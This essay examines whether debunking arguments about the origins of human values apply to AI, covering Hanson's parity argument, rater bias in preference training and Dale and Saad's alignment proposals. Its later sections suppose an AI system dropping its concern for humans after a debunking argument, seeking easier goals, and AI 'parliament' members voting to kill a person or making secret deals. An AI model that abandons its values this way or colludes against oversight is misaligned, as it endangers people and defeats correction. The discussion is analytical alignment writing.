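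Hanson imagines people who want to stop anyone from leaving Earth, because settlers in space would become different and eventually outnumber those who stayed. He thinks the fear of AI is a similar kind of partiality. Many people want to delay AI until we can control its values, but few of them would delay all social change until we could control our grandchildren's values. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes this difference partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

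Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases Hanson's debates with the AI researcher Katja Grace and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In them, Hanson says that argument is a fairly weak cause of value change, because people mostly go along with the world around them. He also expects AI systems to start out much like us. Companies will want to sell systems that behave as though they share their customers' values, and he thinks the easiest way to get that behaviour is to give the systems those values. We raise children in much the same way, pressing them to act as if they had our values until they do.

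Grace suggests that humans have mainly changed their minds about means, while core values such as happiness have stayed much the same. She thinks an AI system could value anything. Hanson answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people can't reliably tell which of their own values are basic. The study of 60 societies, all of which approved of helping kin and exchanging goods fairly, is some evidence for Grace's view. It suggests that human values have varied a lot around a fairly stable core, and nothing guarantees that AI systems would keep to the same core.

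In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we can't predict from an AI system's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that it will probably want things it would kill us to get. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who differ from us, since selection and culture shape them in equally unpredictable ways.

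In a comment on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, one reader replied that most ways of putting iron together don't make a working engine. Engineers who understand engines can still improve the design, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. This is a good reply if people have guided past changes in values at least partly by understanding, but Hanson thinks they mostly haven't.

### How much of the change was blind?

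The premise that past changes didn't track moral truth is too sweeping. Ploughs spread where wheat grew well, which has nothing to do with who deserves a job. But people who turned against slavery after reading books by former slaves were responding to evidence about what slavery does to people.

Even a change with an irrelevant cause can leave people with a better-supported belief than the one they gave up. Someone might first accept that women should have equal access to jobs because factories needed workers, and later find good reasons to believe it. The parity argument is stronger for basic values, such as the conviction that everyone's misery counts equally, because people can give few reasons for them. Its strength also depends on what moral truth is.

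Suppose non-naturalist realists are right about moral truth, and debunkers are right that the history of our values has no relation to it. Then Romans, modern liberals and future AI systems would all hold their basic values without good evidence. But the slaveholder and the abolitionist still couldn't both be right about slavery, and being unable to tell which values are correct wouldn't show that it doesn't matter which ones we hold.

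Third-factor explanations give realists a reason to treat humans and AI systems differently. On Skarsaune's account, many of our beliefs about what is good for us are true because selection made us enjoy the things we value. An AI system that enjoyed nothing would have no such link between its values and what is good for it. It might still learn from human writing that pain is bad, as someone born unable to feel pain can learn it from other people. But its belief would then depend on ours, and might not last if it stopped learning from us.

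AI could also make human value change more arbitrary without having strange values of its own. Naturalists such as Railton think that when a society neglects some people's interests, those people tend to push back, which moves its norms towards what is right. If machines did the work and the policing, rulers would have much less to fear from strikes and revolts, so they could ignore people's interests for longer.

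A constructivist like Street doesn't think there is a neutral standpoint from which to rank the values of different eras. But she can distinguish changes that people would accept after making their attitudes coherent from changes they would reject. A chatbot or another person might help someone make the first kind of change by pointing out a contradiction in their views, but probably not by wearing down their convictions with flattery.

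If there are no moral truths, nothing tracks them, and human and AI-driven changes are equally arbitrary. But then calling a change arbitrary is no criticism of it. And someone who thinks there are no truths about what we have reason to do can't conclude that we have no reason to resist a change.

### Does training debunk a model's moral answers?

Whether AI-driven value change would have the same kinds of causes as human value change depends partly on how companies make AI systems. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Its developers then adjust it, often with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer.

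A model that gives the answer that slavery is wrong would presumably have given a different one if it had been trained only on Roman authors, and so would a person who had grown up among Romans. This doesn't show that the belief is false, but it limits what we can learn from the model's agreement with us. A second thermometer that only copies the first doesn't confirm the temperature. Similarly, if a model's answer matches ours because it was trained on our condemnations of slavery, it is hardly additional evidence that slavery is wrong. The model can still help by producing an argument or exposing an inconsistency that we had missed, because we can check those without trusting the model.

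The ratings raise a different problem. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that even experts can't agree on a list of correct human values, and that the people who rate answers are usually not experts in ethics. They may prefer an answer because it sounds confident or is neatly laid out. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters choose the more confident of two moral answers 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right, and that the confident answer is right half the time. They will then choose the right answer in

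0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

of cases, which is no better than chance. Training on these ratings would make the model sound surer of itself without making it any more reliable about morality.

Sekatskaya's argument is about the method, and it doesn't show how far ratings have distorted any particular model's moral answers. To find out, researchers could compare a model's answers before and after this training, or describe the same act in different words and see whether the verdict changes. If the model condemned an act when the question was "Should I do it?" and approved of the same act when the question was "Would it be wrong to do it?", we would know that something irrelevant had influenced its answers, even if we didn't know whether the act was wrong. Like Vavova's example of biased hiring, this would be a modest debunking argument with a good chance of succeeding.

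Ratings can have good reasons behind them, though. A rater may mark down an answer because it defends torture, and that reason then partly shapes the model's later answers. The training is also deliberate, unlike the plough's influence on women's roles. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted in a comment on Hanson's essay, compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders have selected most dogs for friendliness, and companies likewise try to produce models that are cooperative and harmless.

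AI values may be less accidental than many human ones. But companies try to make the models that they and their customers want, and in a society of slaveholders, the customers might have wanted a model that defended slavery. How arbitrary a model's values are therefore depends a lot on whose preferences shape them and how good those people's reasons are.

### Would the Greeks be glad?

Hanson thinks it would be unfair to deny our descendants the freedom our ancestors gave us to have values they didn't share. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, agrees that there is something uncomfortable about wanting so much control over the values that will steer the future. But he doesn't think we should conclude much from our being glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. A civilisation devoted to causing suffering would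 be just as glad that nobody had stopped it from developing its values.

He suggests asking instead whether the *Greeks* would be glad about what we have become if they could reflect on it. Aristotle thought that some people are slaves by nature. If we could convince him that nobody is, he might agree that abolition was an improvement. It would then have been a mistake, by his own standards, to stop later people from abolishing slavery. A Greek who expected changes of this kind would have had a good reason to leave later generations free to make them.

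Nobody knows how people from the past would judge our values after talking with us. In the debate that Lantz paraphrases, Mowshowitz argues that most of them would come to endorse most of our values. He thinks many ancients worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, so they would stop once they saw that it did no good. Hanson thinks people from the past would mind things such as our disrespect for elders and family lineages, our promiscuity, our preference for romance over family duty, and the way we treat nature. They would probably accept some of our changes and reject others. Aristotle might be easier to persuade about natural slaves than about how much a son owes his father, because the belief in natural slaves is partly about what people are capable of.

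If Hanson is right that reasoning has little to do with how values change, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection. But Carlsmith points out that this would undermine Hanson's advice, because the Greeks would then have had a reason, by their own standards, to prevent us from turning out as we did. And if our own descendants will drift into a world that we would find worthless even after understanding it completely, we have a reason to worry about them as well as about AI.

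This seems right, and it is why the last step of the parity argument fails. Someone who loves her daughter can accept that she would have loved a different child just as much, had one been born, and still refuse to exchange them. Likewise, someone who cares about freedom can admit that her concern has an accidental history and still object to a future without freedom. Her concern isn't evidence that freedom is good, but she doesn't need to prove to a neutral judge that it is before she acts.

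None of this means we should fix today's values in place. Carlsmith wants to leave room for changes we would endorse on reflection. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, similarly warns against locking in values too early. Hanson also raises the serious concern that a civilisation powerful enough to dictate its descendants' values would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. But there are many options between dictating to our descendants and ignoring how they turn out, and parents and teachers use some of them every day.

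### How different is too different?

The parity argument is hardest to answer for people who think even small differences in values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky has argued that a very powerful agent with almost the right goals could still produce a worthless future, because it would pursue those goals to extremes. For example, an agent that valued pleasure but had no sense of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever.

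Carlsmith asks why the worry about small differences in values should apply only to AI. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure might agree about every ordinary case but want to fill the universe with different things. If small differences are disastrous, each has reason to fear the other. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people can trust only themselves, and perhaps not even themselves after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans would produce a future far better than a worthless one, and he takes the conclusion as a reason to question the assumptions behind it.

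Metaethics matters here too. Yudkowsky says that false beliefs about the world get corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but that nothing similar corrects an agent's goals. If so, the same is true of human goals. A realist can hope that all careful reasoners will eventually agree about what matters. An antirealist who trusts humans more than AI has to rely on humans being similar enough to one another, which Carlsmith notes is an empirical claim that still needs defending. The claim is plausible, since humans have similar bodies and emotions and a long childhood, but it makes the gap between humans and AI systems a matter of degree.

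### Distance and speed

The parity argument leaves out a condition that Hanson sets. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says we should accept value change in AI systems and other digital minds if it is roughly similar in style and degree to what humans would have gone through without them, even if it happens much faster.

An example with invented figures shows why we should distinguish how much values change from how fast they change. Suppose that each human generation keeps 90 per cent of the values it inherits and replaces the rest, and that lost values don't return. After ten generations, or 250 years if each lasts 25 years, about 35 per cent (0.9^10) of the original values are left. A digital culture that replaced values at the same rate per generation, but had a new generation every year, would reach that point in ten years. If each digital generation kept only 70 per cent, about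 3 per cent (0.7^10) of the original values would be left after those ten years. Hanson's argument applies to a culture whose values change by the same amount in less time, but it gives us no reason to accept one whose values change much more.

It is hard to predict how far AI systems' values would go astray. Yudkowsky and Soares use ice cream as an example of a taste that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's essay, disagrees, arguing that evolution gave us a rough detector for sugar and fat, so we should expect new foods to set it off. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that this explanation works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasteries. If Lieder is right only about simple cases, we may be able to predict that an AI system's values will go astray but not where they will end up.

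Speed also matters in itself. Hanson says he doesn't see why he should care about clock time rather than the rate at which the important creatures experience events. When he told Mowshowitz that change won't outrun our ability to adapt, Mowshowitz asked who "we" are, and Hanson answered whoever dominates the economy. If AI systems come to dominate it, a change could seem slow to them and still be over before most humans understood it.

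Rapid change could also be more arbitrary. People who suffer under a new practice need time to describe what is happening to them and to get others to listen. Quaker abolitionists needed decades to persuade even their own church. If values changed completely within a few months, mistakes that human societies eventually notice might go uncorrected.

### Hanson's fear of drift

Hanson thinks human value change can be harmful, and in recent years he has argued that modern culture is in serious trouble. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he can no longer stay loyal to his culture. He thinks cultures used to improve because there were many and the ones that worked badly died out. Today, he argues, there are far fewer distinct cultures, they rarely die, and they change faster, so harmful norms can accumulate. He thinks falling birth rates are one result and will eventually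 bring innovation almost to a halt.

In *The End of Culture* (2026), he proposes replacing accidental cultural change with deliberate steering. We would have to learn how to manage cultures, build more competent governments, and persuade people to care more about whether their culture can survive. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026) suggests that competition among AI systems might instead produce cultures that last. People dislike letting markets run their own lives but seem willing to let markets run AI. He worries that people will prevent this competition, either by giving AI systems too many protections or by forcing them to follow human culture.

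This makes it harder for him to object to people who want to steer AI away from outcomes they fear, since he is willing to do the same with human culture. He can reply that his aim is more basic, because a civilisation that collapses won't preserve anybody's values. But a culture that spreads well may still be bad. Households that kept women at home could have spread in this way. One reader asked why we should want AI cultures to become better adapted at all, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans.

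### Which values should AI systems have?

People who build AI systems have to give them some values or other, so they can't wait for philosophers to settle any of this. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine what debunking arguments imply for *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They distinguish four kinds of value that developers might aim for:

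- what humans prefer, or would prefer if they were better informed;
- whatever comes out of some procedure, such as a vote;
- a particular moral standard, such as benefiting all sentient beings;
- a standard that someone still has to work out, such as "whatever the true moral theory says".

Debunking arguments affect all of them. If people prefer that AI systems consider the best evidence, that may include evidence about where human values came from. If developers combine people's preferences, they have to decide whose count. Dale and Saad imagine that humans turn out to be biased against digital minds because of the opportunities for cooperation that our ancestors had. This would cast doubt on a decision to leave digital minds out.

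An argument that debunked all our values would be much more destructive. Dale and Saad point out that developers couldn't avoid it by telling an AI system to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because the decision to do so is itself a value judgement that the argument would undermine. They consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind. But even an unsound argument can matter, because a developer who has misleading evidence for it may still have good reason to lose confidence.

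Constructivism doesn't remove the problem. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief after reflecting on how it evolved. Then evidence about its evolution is evidence that the belief is false on the constructivist's account of moral truth.

How much a loss of confidence matters depends on what we should do when we are unsure about morality. On one view, we should act on whichever moral theory we find most credible. If a debunking argument lowers someone's confidence in a theory from 80 to 55 per cent, they should still act on that theory. On another view, we should weigh each theory by its probability, so the same loss of confidence could change what we ought to do. Dale and Saad think both views have serious problems, so developers can't assume that the first view will protect the values they started with.

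### When an AI system debunks its own values

An AI system might also change its values after encountering a debunking argument. It would have an obvious causal premise, since it would know that humans chose its values and that natural selection shaped those humans. Dale and Saad compare such a system to a child with a strict religious upbringing who begins to doubt what their parents taught.

They doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments. The premises are scattered through human writing, and a system needs the same kind of reasoning for other purposes. If developers left debunking arguments out of training and the system met them later, it might change in ways nobody had tested. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse, because anyone could then alter its values with a bad one. Developers could try to teach it which arguments to accept, but it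 might learn the wrong lesson. A system that learned from Jaquet's argument to distrust tribal feelings about animals might go on to discard the belief that friends and family matter. Or it might look for arguments that would give it easier goals.

Dale and Saad arrive at these possibilities by reasoning and don't report experiments. A system that reasoned well would also notice that a debunking argument removes support for a value without supporting any alternative. If it learned that its concern for humans came from its training, it would have no new reason to harm them, and any value it adopted instead would have a history too. People who learn why evolution made them love their children don't usually stop loving them. But a system that reasoned badly or was only weakly attached to its values might give them up.

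Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little, because handling debunking arguments badly could make a safe system dangerous, while handling them correctly isn't enough to make a dangerous system safe. They also want humans to be able to correct a system that handles these arguments badly.

One proposal is a parliament of AI systems that think in different ways and can act only if most or all of them agree. In a simple test, developers could take three copies of a model and train one to reason as a utilitarian, one to follow common-sense morality, and one to hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. They would then give all three made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unrelated to moral truth. The three would vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger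 budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If all three voted to kill, this version of the parliament would have failed.

The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes. If each had a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument, and these chances were independent, all three would accept it only one time in a thousand. But three copies of one model have learned from the same text and ratings. If that shared training makes them accept the same bad arguments, the chance of all three accepting one could be close to one in ten. Dale and Saad suggest using different designs and training data as well as different instructions, which would help. They also consider making members vote without talking to each other, to prevent groupthink and secret deals.

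A parliament that needs broad agreement will mostly make mistakes by doing nothing. Dale and Saad think this is usually safer than acting wrongly, though they accept that it wouldn't be on a motorway or in combat. It might not be safer in ethics either. An assembly in 1700 that needed unanimous agreement to change anything would have left slavery in place. Its members could have corrected the mistake later, but that would not have helped the people who had died as slaves in the meantime.
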